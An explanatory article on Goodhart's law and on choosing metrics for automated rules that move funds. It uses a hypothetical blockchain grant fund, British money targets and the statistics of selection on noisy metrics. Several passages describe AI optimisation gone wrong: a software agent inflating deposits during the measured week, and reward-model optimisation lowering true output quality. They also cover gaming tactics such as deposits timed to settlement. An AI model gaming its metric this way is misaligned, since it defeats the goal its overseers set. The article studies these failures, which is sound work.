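# Goodhart's law and the choice of metric for automated rules that control funds or parameters

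## Goals, metrics and rules that act on numbers

Goodhart's law says that a number tends to become a worse guide to something once people use it to control that thing. Charles Goodhart, a British economist then at the Bank of England, made this observation about monetary policy in 1975. Writers have since applied it to universities, public administration and machine learning. It matters most for rules that move money or change settings directly from a measurement, because nobody checks before the rule acts whether the number still means what it did when the designers wrote the rule.

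### Terms, and a fund with 22 applicants

The goal, G, is the outcome that the people behind a rule value. They usually cannot measure it, so the rule acts on a metric, M (often called a "proxy"), which they can measure. The discrepancy is the difference between the two, so M = G + discrepancy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) puts the same idea in terms of states. Each state s of a system has a goal value G(s) and a metric value M(s). A regulator who cannot see G(s) admits only states where M(s) reaches some threshold c. Raising c increases the optimisation pressure, which is how hard a rule selects options, or pushes behaviour, to get a higher M. An automated decision rule moves funds or changes parameters based on measured inputs, without a fresh human judgement each time.

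A hypothetical fund has 22 applicants and enough money for five grants. Its backers want to help a blockchain network, a shared public ledger on which developers build financial applications. They want more people to find the network useful, and to keep finding it useful after the grant money has run out. The fund can't measure this directly, so it uses total value locked (TVL), the market value of the assets that users have deposited in an application.

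Suppose one applicant, a lending service, would attract $50 million of deposits, of which $30 million would belong to people who stay because the service suits them. In millions of dollars, the goal G is 30, the metric M is 50 and the discrepancy is 20. Another applicant makes a tool that stops users sending money to the wrong address. The tool holds no deposits, so its M is zero however useful it is, and its discrepancy is negative.

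Choosing 5 of 22 applicants puts fairly mild pressure on the metric, since almost one in four gets through. With the same metric, the pressure would be much stronger if 2,200 had applied, or if the 22 had been told a year ahead that grants would depend on deposits.

### Money targets in Britain

Central banks in the early 1970s wanted to control inflation but could not act on it directly, so they looked for an intermediate quantity that they could influence and that moved with spending. Their candidate was the stock of money. Economists distinguish narrow money (M1) from broad money (M3), which includes more interest-bearing deposits. A demand-for-money equation predicts how much of either people will hold, given incomes, prices and interest rates. If the equation is stable, the growth of money can help estimate the growth of spending.

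Goodhart (1997) recalls in *Whither Now?* that the Bank's research in 1970 found a quite stable equation for both aggregates. The Bank then used his work as one argument for ending the direct controls on bank credit, in place more or less continuously since 1939. If the equation was stable, interest rates alone ought to be able to steer the money stock. The new regime began in September 1971.

The M3 equation failed almost at once. Banks were now competing for large deposits by offering much higher interest rates, and at times a well-placed borrower could arguably profit by taking out a bank loan and depositing the money straight away. In *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, a 1974 Bank research paper, Hacche fitted equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. M3 exceeded the forecast by more than twice the equation's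 standard error in eight of those quarters. For M1, only two of the ten errors were that large.

Goodhart noticed the same thing abroad, where the equation that broke down most emphatically was almost always the one for the aggregate the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He wrote this up as what he calls a jocular footnote for a conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. In the 1975 wording, which Manheim and Garrabrant reproduce, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" under pressure "for control purposes". The blunter version in his memoir omits "tend to".

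The evidence behind the footnote was thin. It came from a few countries over about three years, a period that also included an oil shock and a property crash. The British episode also fits the popular reading of the law less well than one might expect from its fame, because Britain published no money target until 1976 and the banks of 1972 were competing for business, with no reason to care what M3 looked like. Hacche and Goodhart both attribute the shift in the relation to the reform of 1971, which the authorities had made partly because they trusted the relation.

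The sterling crisis of 1976 pushed the government into publishing monetary targets, and in 1980 a new Conservative government made £M3, the sterling part of broad money, the centrepiece of its financial strategy. The Bank of England, including Goodhart, had warned that the link between £M3 and incomes was too unreliable for that role. That summer the authorities removed the "corset", a scheme that penalised banks for letting their interest-bearing deposits grow too fast. Business that the banks had routed around the corset returned to their books, and £M3 rose by nearly 5% in a single month, when the Bank had forecast a little over 2%.

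Robin Leigh-Pemberton, the head of the Bank of England, acknowledged in an October 1986 lecture, printed as *Financial change and broad money*, that only two of the last six annual targets for £M3 had been met, one of them after the government had raised the target range. The underlying problem was a fall in velocity, the ratio of national income to the money stock. A table in Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament, gives the velocity of M3 as 3.67 in 1980 and 2.64 in 1986, so each pound of broad money corresponded to about 28% less national income in 1986 than in 1980. The government dropped its explicit target for broad money in March 1987, according to Hansard (1987).

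Inflation, meanwhile, had fallen from a peak of over 20% to about 3%. As Leigh-Pemberton himself pointed out, policy had moved closer to its goal even though the metric had failed. One likely reason is that nobody followed the metric mechanically. The overshoot called for higher interest rates, but Goodhart recalls that a sharp recession and a punishing exchange rate made it a bad time to raise them. An automated rule tied to £M3 would have kept tightening anyway. In 1984 the Bank of England's *Some aspects of UK monetary policy* had asked where a target system should sit on a scale from strictly mechanical to totally discretionary. Britain's was well towards the discretionary end.

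### Strathern, Campbell and Lucas

Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's words: a measure that "becomes a target" "ceases to be a good measure". Strathern (1997) was writing about the audit of British universities in *'Improving ratings'*. Her version is more general than Goodhart's, which says that the relation between two variables tends to collapse, and it is stronger because it leaves no room for degrees. Degrees matter for a fund, because a metric whose link to the goal has weakened may still be better than drawing lots. *On the strength of goodhart's law*, by Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, describes recent formal work that distinguishes proxies whose optimisation still serves the goal from those whose optimisation damages it.

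Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell set out in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), holds that the more weight a social indicator carries in decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. The claim about distortion goes beyond Goodhart's law. When a regularity collapses, its users lose information, as the Bank did when it could no longer infer spending from M3. Campbell adds that the process itself is harmed, as when an applicant to the fund stops improving its product and spends the year courting depositors. Manheim and Garrabrant think Campbell arguably formulated the idea before Goodhart.

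The Lucas critique, named after the economist Robert Lucas, offers a reason why statistical regularities break down. People take the current policy into account when they make decisions, so a coefficient estimated from those decisions changes when the policy does. The textbook example is the old finding that inflation was high when unemployment was low. Some economists wrongly inferred from it that a government could achieve lasting low unemployment by accepting higher inflation.

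Unlike Goodhart's remark, this diagnosis implies that someone who can model the underlying decisions can predict the new relation. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) does this for prediction models whose inputs people can alter at a cost. If the cost rises with the square of the alteration, the resulting bias is proportional to the sum of the squared weights that the model puts on its inputs. A rule that relies heavily on one number therefore invites disproportionately more tampering with it.

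Goodhart's law is also the broader of the two in one respect. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a central-banking blog's repost of an entry evidently written by Goodhart himself, observes that the authorities want to show that they have hit their target, so they may change their own behaviour or ignore manipulation of the figures by the people they regulate.

### Three kinds of governor

The governor of an automated decision rule is whatever applies the rule, which can be a formula, a software agent or a market. The name is an analogy with the device that regulates an engine's speed.

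A fixed formula takes listed inputs and returns a decision. Goodhart describes something close to one that the International Monetary Fund used in the late 1960s. The Fund and a borrowing country agreed on objectives for output, prices and the trade balance. These objectives implied a level of national income in money terms, which went into a demand-for-money equation. Subtracting the money expected from abroad gave a quarterly ceiling on domestic credit, with some margin for error. The country had to stay under the ceiling to draw the next part of its loan. The grant fund could use a one-line formula: rank the applicants by growth in TVL over the past 90 days and pay the top five. Everyone can read such a formula in advance, and it can return only the options written into it.

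A software agent receives an objective and works out its own actions. If told to raise the network's TVL as far as possible with the grant budget, it might pick five sensible projects. It might also find an option nobody had listed, such as paying large depositors to keep their assets on the network for the week TVL is measured, which raises TVL more per dollar. Because the agent can search beyond the 22 applicants, it puts more optimization pressure on the same metric.

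A decision market is a set of markets, one for each option, in which traders set prices that estimate what the metric will be if that option goes ahead. The economist Robin Hanson proposed governing countries this way and called it futarchy. The public would vote on the metric, and the government would carry out the option with the best market estimate. *An Introduction to Futarchy* (Buterin, 2014) works through a case with two options, bailing out the banks or not.

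1. The metric is gross domestic product (GDP) in ten years' time. An exchange opens a "yes" market and a "no" market. A contract in either promises $1 for every trillion dollars of GDP at that date.
2. Trading runs for two weeks. The "yes" contract averages $24.94 and the "no" contract $26.20, which amounts to a forecast of $24.94 trillion with a bailout and $26.20 trillion without one.
3. The government compares the two averages and does not bail out the banks.
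4. The exchange reverses every trade in the "yes" market, and those traders get their money back.
5. Ten years later comes settlement, the measurement that determines what the contracts pay. Each "no" contract pays according to actual GDP.

Buterin writes that holders then receive $26.20 per contract, but that would be true only if the forecast were exactly right. Someone who had bought at $26.20 would gain 80 cents a contract if GDP came in at $27 trillion and lose $1.20 if it came in at $25 trillion. The seller of each contract gets the opposite result, and a seller who does not already own contracts must put down collateral to cover the eventual payment. The whole case for trusting the price is that these gains and losses give people who think it is wrong a reason to trade until it moves.

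The grant fund could open 22 such markets, each on the TVL that one project would have a year after receiving a grant. It would fund the five projects with the highest average prices and cancel all bets on the other 17, so nobody could find out whether those 17 forecasts were accurate. A subtler problem, called decision selection bias, arises when people read a price that depends on a choice as the effect of that choice. It belongs with the discussion of causation.

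The traders forecast M, so a trader who is sure that a project is worthless, and equally sure that it will attract deposits, should buy. A very good decision market would give the fund an accurate estimate of TVL for each of the five winners without changing the discrepancy.

### Maximisers and set-point controllers

Any of these governors can use a metric in one of two ways. A maximiser raises the metric as far as it can, while a set-point controller holds it near a stated value, as a thermostat does with temperature. "Pay the five projects with the most TVL" is a maximiser's rule. A set-point rule would pay out grants while the network's TVL is below $400 million and stop once it passes $500 million.

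British money targets worked as set points. Hansard's *Monetary policy* records that the Chancellor set a range of 5 to 9% for the growth of £M3 in 1985–86. Growth of 11% would be a reason to tighten policy and growth of 3% a reason to ease it, while growth of 7% would require no change. A maximiser counts every increase in M as an improvement, so it keeps raising M into ranges where nobody has observed how M and G relate. The operators of a set-point controller can instead choose a value with which they have some experience.

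Goodhart's own case shows the limits of that advantage. Nobody was trying to maximize or minimize M3, and the range was never extreme. The relation still drifted, because banks, building societies and companies were changing how they borrowed and saved. A modest set point protects against excess, but it does little when a number's meaning changes while its value stays within the band.

### Wrong from the start, or broken by use

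Some metrics fail without any pressure on them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known case among automated rules. American hospitals were using commercial software to decide which patients should get extra help with complex illnesses. The goal was to reach the patients with the greatest need, but the software gave priority to those with the highest predicted health-care costs.

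The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, so at any given score the Black patients were considerably sicker. Removing the disparity would raise the Black share of patients the software selected automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%, according to the study. No one had gamed the score. The gap arose because cost had never matched need, so a more accurate prediction of cost would have reproduced the gap more closely.

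M3 looks like the opposite case. Its relation to income fitted data from the 1960s well, and a second Bank study, in March 1972, still found such equations accurate enough to guide policy, when M3 was already growing faster than they predicted. The obvious way to tell the two cases apart is to check the metric against data from before anyone relied on it, a test that M3 passes and cost fails.

The check is less conclusive than it sounds. Hacche listed three possible explanations for the equation's failure: it had left something out, its coefficients were badly estimated, or the world had changed after 1971. He thought the third applied best, and the equation did explain M3 better once he added the interest rate on certificates of deposit, which banks were now using to compete. But when he re-estimated the M3 equation for the 1960s, the coefficient on income was not statistically distinguishable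 from zero. He attributed this to a stricter method of estimation. It may also mean that the regularity was always weaker than the Bank had supposed.

The two faults need different fixes. A metric that was wrong from the start needs replacing, and better historical data will show what to replace it with. A closer fit to historical data gives little protection against a metric breaking under use, because the data comes from a time when nobody was trying to influence the metric. Even if the grant fund found that TVL tracked usefulness perfectly well across last year's applications, it still would not know what will happen once a grant depends on TVL.

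### Four variants, and who does the pushing

Garrabrant divided the breakdowns into four kinds, which Manheim and Garrabrant later developed further. In regressional Goodhart, selecting on an imperfect metric also selects for its error, so the selected options look better than they are. In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the system to states where the old link between metric and goal no longer holds. In causal Goodhart, the rule relies on a correlation between metric and goal that breaks when the rule intervenes. In adversarial Goodhart, agents with goals of their own exploit the metric because the rule uses it. The four kinds often occur together.

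The rule itself creates some of the pressure on the metric. Even if all 22 teams were honest and had never heard of TVL, picking the top five would favour projects whose TVL happened to overstate their merit, which is enough for regressional Goodhart. If the fund then spends money on raising TVL, rather than only ranking projects by it, causal Goodhart becomes possible too.

The teams that hope for grants can attract more deposits, for instance by offering a bonus to anyone who deposits before the deadline. A decision market adds a third group, the traders. A trader who holds contracts on a project's TVL can make a large deposit just before settlement and withdraw it the next day. A trader who wants a particular project to win can buy its contracts to raise their price. Buterin reports an objection that manipulation can start even earlier, when the metric is chosen, because a group that would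 once have lobbied for a harmful policy can instead lobby to add a component that the policy is known to raise.

People can distort a metric without intending to. In 1973, some British borrowers put their bank loans straight back on deposit to profit from the difference in interest rates, which inflated M3, a measure of the money supply.

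## Selecting on a noisy metric

Regressional Goodhart, in which a rule selects for error as well as merit, is the easiest of the four variants to quantify. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the difference between the metric M and the goal G as a normally distributed error, so M = G + error. They argue that this variant is the most fundamental because it affects every inexact metric.

### How much of a high score to believe

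Suppose the grant fund has a forecast of the lasting deposits that a grant to each of its 22 applicants would bring in. It measures deposits relative to the average applicant, so a project can score below zero. The true effects, G, follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a standard deviation of $10 million. The forecast errors are independent of G and follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

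How large a G should the fund expect from a project that scores m?

1. Because the error is independent of G, the covariance of G and M is just the variance of G, which is 10² = 100.
2. The variance of M is the sum of the two variances, 100 + 100 = 200, so scores have a standard deviation of about $14.1 million.
3. When two quantities are jointly normal, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line. Its slope is their covariance divided by the variance of the predictor.

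The result is E[G | M = m] = Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(error)) × m, which here is 100/200 × m, or half the score. Statisticians call this pull towards the average "shrinkage".

The highest of 22 draws from a normal distribution averages about 1.91 standard deviations above the mean. The fund's best score therefore averages about $27 million, of which about $13.5 million is the project's true effect and the rest is error. If the fund pays the top five projects, their scores average about $18 million and their true effects about $9 million.

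The forecasts are still well worth having. The project they select has an expected effect of about $13.5 million, compared with zero for a project chosen at random and about $19 million for the best applicant if the fund could observe G directly. Having more applicants also helps. With 2,200 of them, the top score would average about $49 million and the project's true effect about $24.5 million. Both the true effect and its shortfall from the score would therefore rise from about $13.5 million to about $24.5 million.

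Unbiased forecasts reliably disappoint because the fund chooses projects with high scores, and among those projects the errors average well above zero. The errors do average zero across all applicants, and across all projects with any given true effect, but the fund doesn't know the true effects when it chooses.

### The winner's curse and the optimiser's curse

Bidders at auctions have the same problem. If several companies estimate the value of an oil field and each bids close to its estimate, the company with the most inflated estimate tends to win and overpay, which is called the winner's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that a decision maker with no rivals suffers something similar just by choosing the option with the highest estimate. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), traces the term to their paper.

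Their simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero, and estimates whose errors have a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who picks that option should expect its true value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85. With 30 options, the expected shortfall is about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage quoted in the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

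The curse weakens when the options differ in true value, though less than Smith and Winkler originally reported. They corrected an error in their simulation in 2007 (Smith and Winkler, 2007). When neighbouring options are one standard deviation apart in true value, the corrected expected disappointment is 0.54, up from 0.22, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. When they are three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the success rate rises to 98%.

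Companies that run many online experiments are subject to the winner's curse when they use the same data to choose the winning changes and to report their effects. Mudd and colleagues (2025) find that the resulting bias grows with the sampling noise and the selection threshold, and shrinks as the true effect grows. A grant fund would make the same mistake if it chose projects by their forecasts and then judged the round by adding up the winners' forecasts.

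Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The decision maker starts with a prior distribution for the true values, states how accurate the estimates are, and ranks the options by the expected true value given both. In the fund's case this means halving every score. Halving leaves the order unchanged, so the top-scored project is still the best choice, but it can change whether the fund should pay for any project at all. If a grant has to bring in $15 million to justify its cost, a score of $27 million appears to clear that threshold, but the expected effect of $13.5 million falls short.

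The order does change when some forecasts are more reliable than others. Keep the standard deviation of G at $10 million and compare three projects:

| Score | Standard deviation of its error | Share of the score to believe | Expected true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40m | $20m | 0.2 | $8m |
| $27m | $10m | 0.5 | $13.5m |
| $20m | $5m | 0.8 | $16m |

The correction reverses the ranking. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* makes the same point with boxes of gold coins. One box has a reliable label of 50. Nine others have labels that are off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die, and the highest of these labels is 60. Each of the nine contains 45 coins.

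Other commenters there ask where the prior is supposed to come from, and it is a fair question. One answer is a hierarchical model, which treats the 22 true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the whole batch. The fund can see that its scores have a variance of about 200. If earlier rounds suggest an error variance of about 100, the remaining 100 must come from real differences between projects. A decision market supplies poor data for this, however, because its record of past errors covers only the winners, whose errors were unusually favourable. (The forecasts in a real contest, held by the blockchain network Optimism, belong with the discussion of value locked.)

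### Is this Goodhart's law at all?

The essay *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart should not count as a case of Goodhart's law. Height helps in basketball, though the best player may be 6'3" rather than seven feet tall. If average ability keeps rising with height across the whole range, height is as good a guide among the very tall as among everyone else. On this view, regressional Goodhart is the observation that people who can't measure something perfectly won't optimise it perfectly, which hardly needs a law. The author would prefer to keep the name for failures beyond that unavoidable error.

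Manheim's short reply mostly refers the critic to the 2018 paper and to later work, which he says concedes or addresses many of the points. The 2018 paper defines a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between goal and proxy, caused by optimisation. In the fund's example, one such relationship, the correlation between score and true effect, falls from 0.71 among all applicants to about 0.43 among the top 23% and about 0.30 among the top 1%. The critic grants that correlations fall this way when the range narrows, but doubts that the taxonomy was meant to describe this.

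The critic has the stronger argument when errors are normally distributed. An extra dollar of forecast is worth 50 cents of true effect whether the forecast is $5 million or $50 million. The correlation falls because the finalists are similar, which matters if the fund has to separate fifth place from sixth but is no reason to select less strictly. However, the same equation, M = G + error, can produce a real collapse without anyone changing their behaviour, depending on how often very large errors occur.

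### Light and heavy tails

The tail of a distribution describes how quickly extreme values become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) uses the standard definition, under which a distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Its chance of exceeding the mean by four standard deviations is about 1/700 of its chance of exceeding the mean by two. Under a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is proportional to x^(−2.5), doubling x divides that chance by less than six, however large x is.

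The most likely explanation for a very high score depends on how G and the error are distributed. If both are normal, a very high score most likely means that both are fairly large, with each contributing a fixed proportion of the total. If the error is heavy-tailed and G is not, the top scorer is far more likely to be an ordinary project with an extreme error than a good project with a fairly large one.

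*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves several results of this kind, nearly all of which assume that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. If both are normally distributed, the correlation between the metric and the goal among the top scorers goes to zero as selection gets harder, but extremely slowly. If the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the discrepancy follows a power law, harder selection first raises the expected goal, then lowers it back to its value without selection.

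Along the way, the correlation between score and G turns negative among the top scorers. Suppose the error follows a power law whose density falls as x^(−3.5), and a project needs a score of at least 10 to pass. A project with G = 0 then needs an error of at least 10, while a project with G = 1 needs only 9. Under a power law, errors above a higher minimum tend to exceed it by more. The worse projects that pass therefore have the higher average score, about 16.7 for G = 0 against 16 for G = 1.

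El-Mhamdi and Hoang conclude from their results, as a rule of thumb, that when the metric and the goal have correlation ρ, selecting a fraction smaller than √(ρ⁻² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.9 the limit is the top 49%, and at 0.99 it is the top 14%. Picking the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. The fund picks five out of 22, so it would need a correlation of about 0.975.

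That would rule out almost any selection in practice, and it is too strict as a general rule. In the normal example, where the correlation is 0.71, selection helps at every level. Even with heavy-tailed errors, the rule can be far off. When El-Mhamdi and Hoang gave the goal a power law of its own, with a thinner tail than the discrepancy's, the rule put the danger point at about the top 1 in 256, but the expected goal began to fall only at about the top 1 in 4 million. If the goal has the heavier tail, M becomes a better guide as selection gets stricter, because the most extreme scores then come from exceptional projects.

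Kwa and colleagues, who study the training of language models on human ratings, reached matching conclusions for selection above a threshold. Their two theorems assume that the error is independent of the goal. If the error is heavy-tailed and the goal's tail is sufficiently lighter, the goal's expected value returns to its unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value rises without bound.

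Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, sort such outcomes by what happens to the goal as the threshold on M goes up:

| Outcome | Correlation of G and M among those selected | Expected goal | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum | Heavy-tailed goal, independent light-tailed error |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum | Goal and error both normal, with more variance in the goal |
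| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Light-tailed goal, independent heavy-tailed error |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum | Heavy-tailed error that is largest for the worst projects |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one. Their definitions can differ from the newer ones. For example, when the goal lies between 0 and 1 and the error follows a power law, the case is strong by the older definition, because the correlation turns negative, but only weak by the newer one, because the goal falls no lower than its average.

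### Errors that depend on the goal

A metric's error is often related to the project's merit, although it is convenient to assume the two are independent. Deposits, for example, probably understate the merit of useful tools that hold no assets and overstate the merit of applications that pay people to deposit.

Majka and El-Mhamdi show how covariance between the goal and the discrepancy affects selection when both are normally distributed. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. As the threshold m rises, the expected goal of the selected projects approaches (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m. Suppose a = 100 and b = 25, so the standard deviation of the discrepancy is half that of the goal. For a high threshold, the expected goal is then about 80% of the threshold if c = 0, 71% if c = 25 (the metric tends to overstate better projects more), and 100%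 if c = −25 (it tends to overstate them less).

The last figure qualifies the claim that regressional Goodhart cannot be avoided, because a fund can avoid the disappointment completely by shrinking its scores correctly. The coefficient is exactly 1 whenever c = −b, and correctly shrunk scores meet that condition. In the original example, the halved scores have a = 100, b = 50 and c = −50, which gives 50/50. But arithmetic can't recover information that the forecasts never contained, so the fund's best pick is worth $13.5 million and not $19 million.

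Majka and El-Mhamdi state the result for a goal with more variance than the discrepancy, and it can fail without that condition. If the goal has variance a = 100, the discrepancy has variance b = 400 and their covariance is c = −150, the coefficient is −0.25, so harder selection lowers the expected goal even though all the variables are normal. In this example the covariance of G and M is a + c = −50, so the metric was negatively correlated with the goal before any selection, and a check against historical data would have caught this. If goal and metric are jointly normal and positively correlated in ordinary data, selection alone never lowers the expected goal.

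A metric that passes the historical check can still fail if the size of the error varies with the goal, even when the errors are light-tailed and average zero at each value of the goal. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote. The true value, G, is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Mediocre projects, those with G between −1 and 1, have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other projects have none. A project without error scores above 6 only if G is above 6, which happens about once in a billion. A project with G = 1 needs an error above 5, which happens about six times in a thousand. Nearly every project that scores above 6 is therefore mediocre. Kwa and colleagues give the limit of the expected goal as zero. It should be 1, because projects at the top of the mediocre range pass most easily, but either way the expected goal stops rising while the metric climbs.

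The expected goal can also fall toward zero. In Majka and El-Mhamdi's example of the strong case, the goal is never negative, has an average of 1, and is usually small. The discrepancy has a power-law tail and tends to be larger when the goal is smaller. With a density that falls as x^(−3) and a minimum error of 1, the expected goal is about 1/400 at a threshold of 20 and about 1/1,600 at a threshold of 40. A lighter tail reduces it further. If the density falls as x^(−4), the expected goal at a threshold of 20 is only about 1/8,000, because in this model only a still smaller goal could have produced so large an error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which the goal has no lower limit and its expected value falls without bound.

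These examples were constructed to show what is possible. El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a system that recommends content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The metric underestimated this drift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal across 100,000 candidate systems. The candidate with the highest metric scored 986 on the goal, while the best candidate scored 56,539. They call the result suggestive rather than compelling, which seems right for a model with one user and a handful of parameters.

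Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, go further and argue that for general-purpose AI systems the strong case is plausibly the default, and that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The theorems don't establish how common the strong case is, because they start from a given shape of error, which has to be measured. Kwa and colleagues measured the scores of two models that rate the output of language models, and found them consistent with light tails. Yet in earlier experiments with such models, the true quality of the output had declined under heavy optimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that error and goal were not independent, in which case light tails alone would not have ruled out the decline.

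### What an outlier should tell a fund

Heavy tails are a greater concern with financial quantities. Kwa and colleagues treat it as known that financial returns are heavy-tailed, and El-Mhamdi and Hoang cite work that finds long tails in market fluctuations and across economics. TVL measures deposits rather than returns, but it values them at market prices, so it moves with token prices. A single large depositor can also account for most of an application's total. This evidence is not conclusive, because the effect of selecting on TVL depends on how heavy the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal is compared with the tail of the goal itself. The goal may also be heavy-tailed, if a few applications end up more useful than all the others together.

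Suppose that in the running example, forecast errors still have a standard deviation of $10 million for 95% of projects, but $100 million for the other 5%, perhaps because those forecasts depend on what one rich depositor will do. Among 22 projects, about one would have the larger standard deviation, and the fund can't tell which.

| Score | Chance that the project has the large error | Expected true effect |
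|---|---|---|
| $20m | 2% | $9.8m |
| $30m | 6% | $14.1m |
| $40m | 27% | $14.7m |
| $50m | 77% | $6.1m |
| $60m | 98% | $1.2m |

The old rule of halving the score still works reasonably well up to about $35 million. Beyond $40 million, a higher score means a lower expected effect, and the fund would do better with a project that scored $20 million than with one that scored $60 million. This mixture of two normal distributions technically has a light tail, and at far higher scores the expected effect rises again by about one cent per dollar of score. But within the range of scores the fund will ever receive, the mixture behaves like a heavy-tailed distribution.

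This example is the earlier case of unequal errors, except that the fund doesn't know which project has the unreliable forecast. If it knew, it would give that score a weight of about 1% and every other score a weight of 50%, and the ranking problem would disappear. The most useful response to an outlier is therefore to find out what kind of forecast produced it, for instance by checking how many depositors the number is based on. Rejecting or capping very high scores is easier, but if usefulness is heavy-tailed, a cap hides the applicants the fund most wants to find. Deciding how far to limit selection is part of designing the metric.

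The fund could help decide between these possibilities by comparing what its highest scorers in past rounds achieved with what its middling winners did. With five grants a round, and about one unreliable forecast among 22 applicants, it would need many rounds before the comparison meant much.

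## Pushing a metric beyond the range where it worked

When forecast errors are normal and independent of merit, a higher forecast always means higher expected merit. That result assumes that the relationship between forecast and merit stays the same for a project ten times the size of any the fund has seen. Extremal Goodhart refers to cases where this assumption fails.

### A curve mistaken for a line

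Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways a metric can fail outside the range where it worked. In what they call model insufficiency, the metric rests on a relation that is too simple, and the terms it leaves out are small in the ordinary range but large outside it. In a change of regime, the relation is correct in the observed range, but a different process takes over past some point.

Suppose the fund has records of past projects that held between $10 million and $50 million of deposits, and that a project with D million dollars of deposits ends up with 0.8D − 0.002D² million dollars of lasting deposits. The squared term is negative because a lending service that takes in more money than borrowers want has to pay its depositors less, and eventually even people who liked the service leave. The fund doesn't know this formula, so it estimates lasting deposits with a straight line between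 the two ends of its range, 1 + 0.68D.

| Deposits | Lasting deposits according to the line | Actual lasting deposits |
|---|---|---|
| $30m | $21.4m | $22.2m |
| $50m | $35m | $35m |
| $200m | $137m | $80m |
| $400m | $273m | $0 |

Between $10 million and $50 million, the line differs from the curve by at most $0.8 million. If individual projects scatter around the curve with a standard deviation of $10 million, the fund would need records of about 7,000 projects for a conventional statistical test to have a 50% chance of detecting the bend, and it has a few dozen at best.

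As an example of a change of regime, suppose the line is exactly right up to $100 million, but professional thieves ignore applications that hold less than that and attack those that hold more. Collecting more records of small applications would eventually reveal the bend in the first example, but it would never reveal the thieves. Manheim and Garrabrant's own example is a wind gauge that reads too low above the speed it was built for.

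Regressional Goodhart is a different error, and its remedies would not fix this one. When the top forecast of $27 million turns out to be worth $13.5 million, a second, independent forecast would have corrected much of the error. For the $400 million project, a second forecast made with the same line would again be $273 million. Halving the score fixes the regressional problem, but here it would still leave $137 million for a project that will keep nothing.

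### What happens to the things a metric leaves out

Such a bend often occurs because raising the metric uses up something else of value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which people value. The attributes draw on shared resources, so once the resources are fully used, raising one attribute means lowering another, though no attribute can fall below its minimum. The metric covers only some of the attributes, and an agent keeps changing the world in small steps to raise it.

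Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources on an attribute that the metric covers. That would raise the metric, so the process could not yet have settled.

That need not be a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. The second theorem gives the conditions under which the total value falls below any level one cares to name:

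- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

The first condition holds, for example, if the values and costs of the attributes add up, an extra unit of any attribute costs at least some fixed amount, and that unit's value relative to its cost shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. When both conditions hold, every metric that omits any attribute eventually does harm, however the agent optimises it.

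Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a content recommender that has four attributes, but two are enough to show the problem. Suppose a project team divides its effort between attracting deposits (x) and keeping them secure (y). The total value is x + y, neither x nor y can be negative, and the team's resources limit x² + y² to at most 100. The fund rewards only x.

| Deposits, x (the metric) | Security, y | Total value |
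|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.80 | 11.80 |
| 5 | 8.66 | 13.66 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 9 | 4.36 | 13.36 |
| 9.9 | 1.41 | 11.31 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 |

At first the metric is a good guide, because the team has neglected deposits and a little more effort on them adds far more value than the lost security takes away. At 7.07 the gain and the loss are equal, and beyond that point each increase in the metric lowers the total. The last step, from 9.9 to 10, raises the metric by 1% and removes all the remaining security.

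The loss stops at a total of 10 because security can't fall below zero. If it could, and if the value and cost functions were different, the loss might have no limit. Suppose the two attributes, x and y, can sum to at most 0, and the total value is −e^(−x) − e^(−y). The best total is −2, with both attributes at zero. If the agent pushes x to 3, y falls to −3 and the total to about −20. At x = 6, the total is about −403. For the fund, how far the omitted attribute can fall depends on the kind of project. A tool that holds no assets can at worst be useless, while a lending service can lose everything its users deposited.

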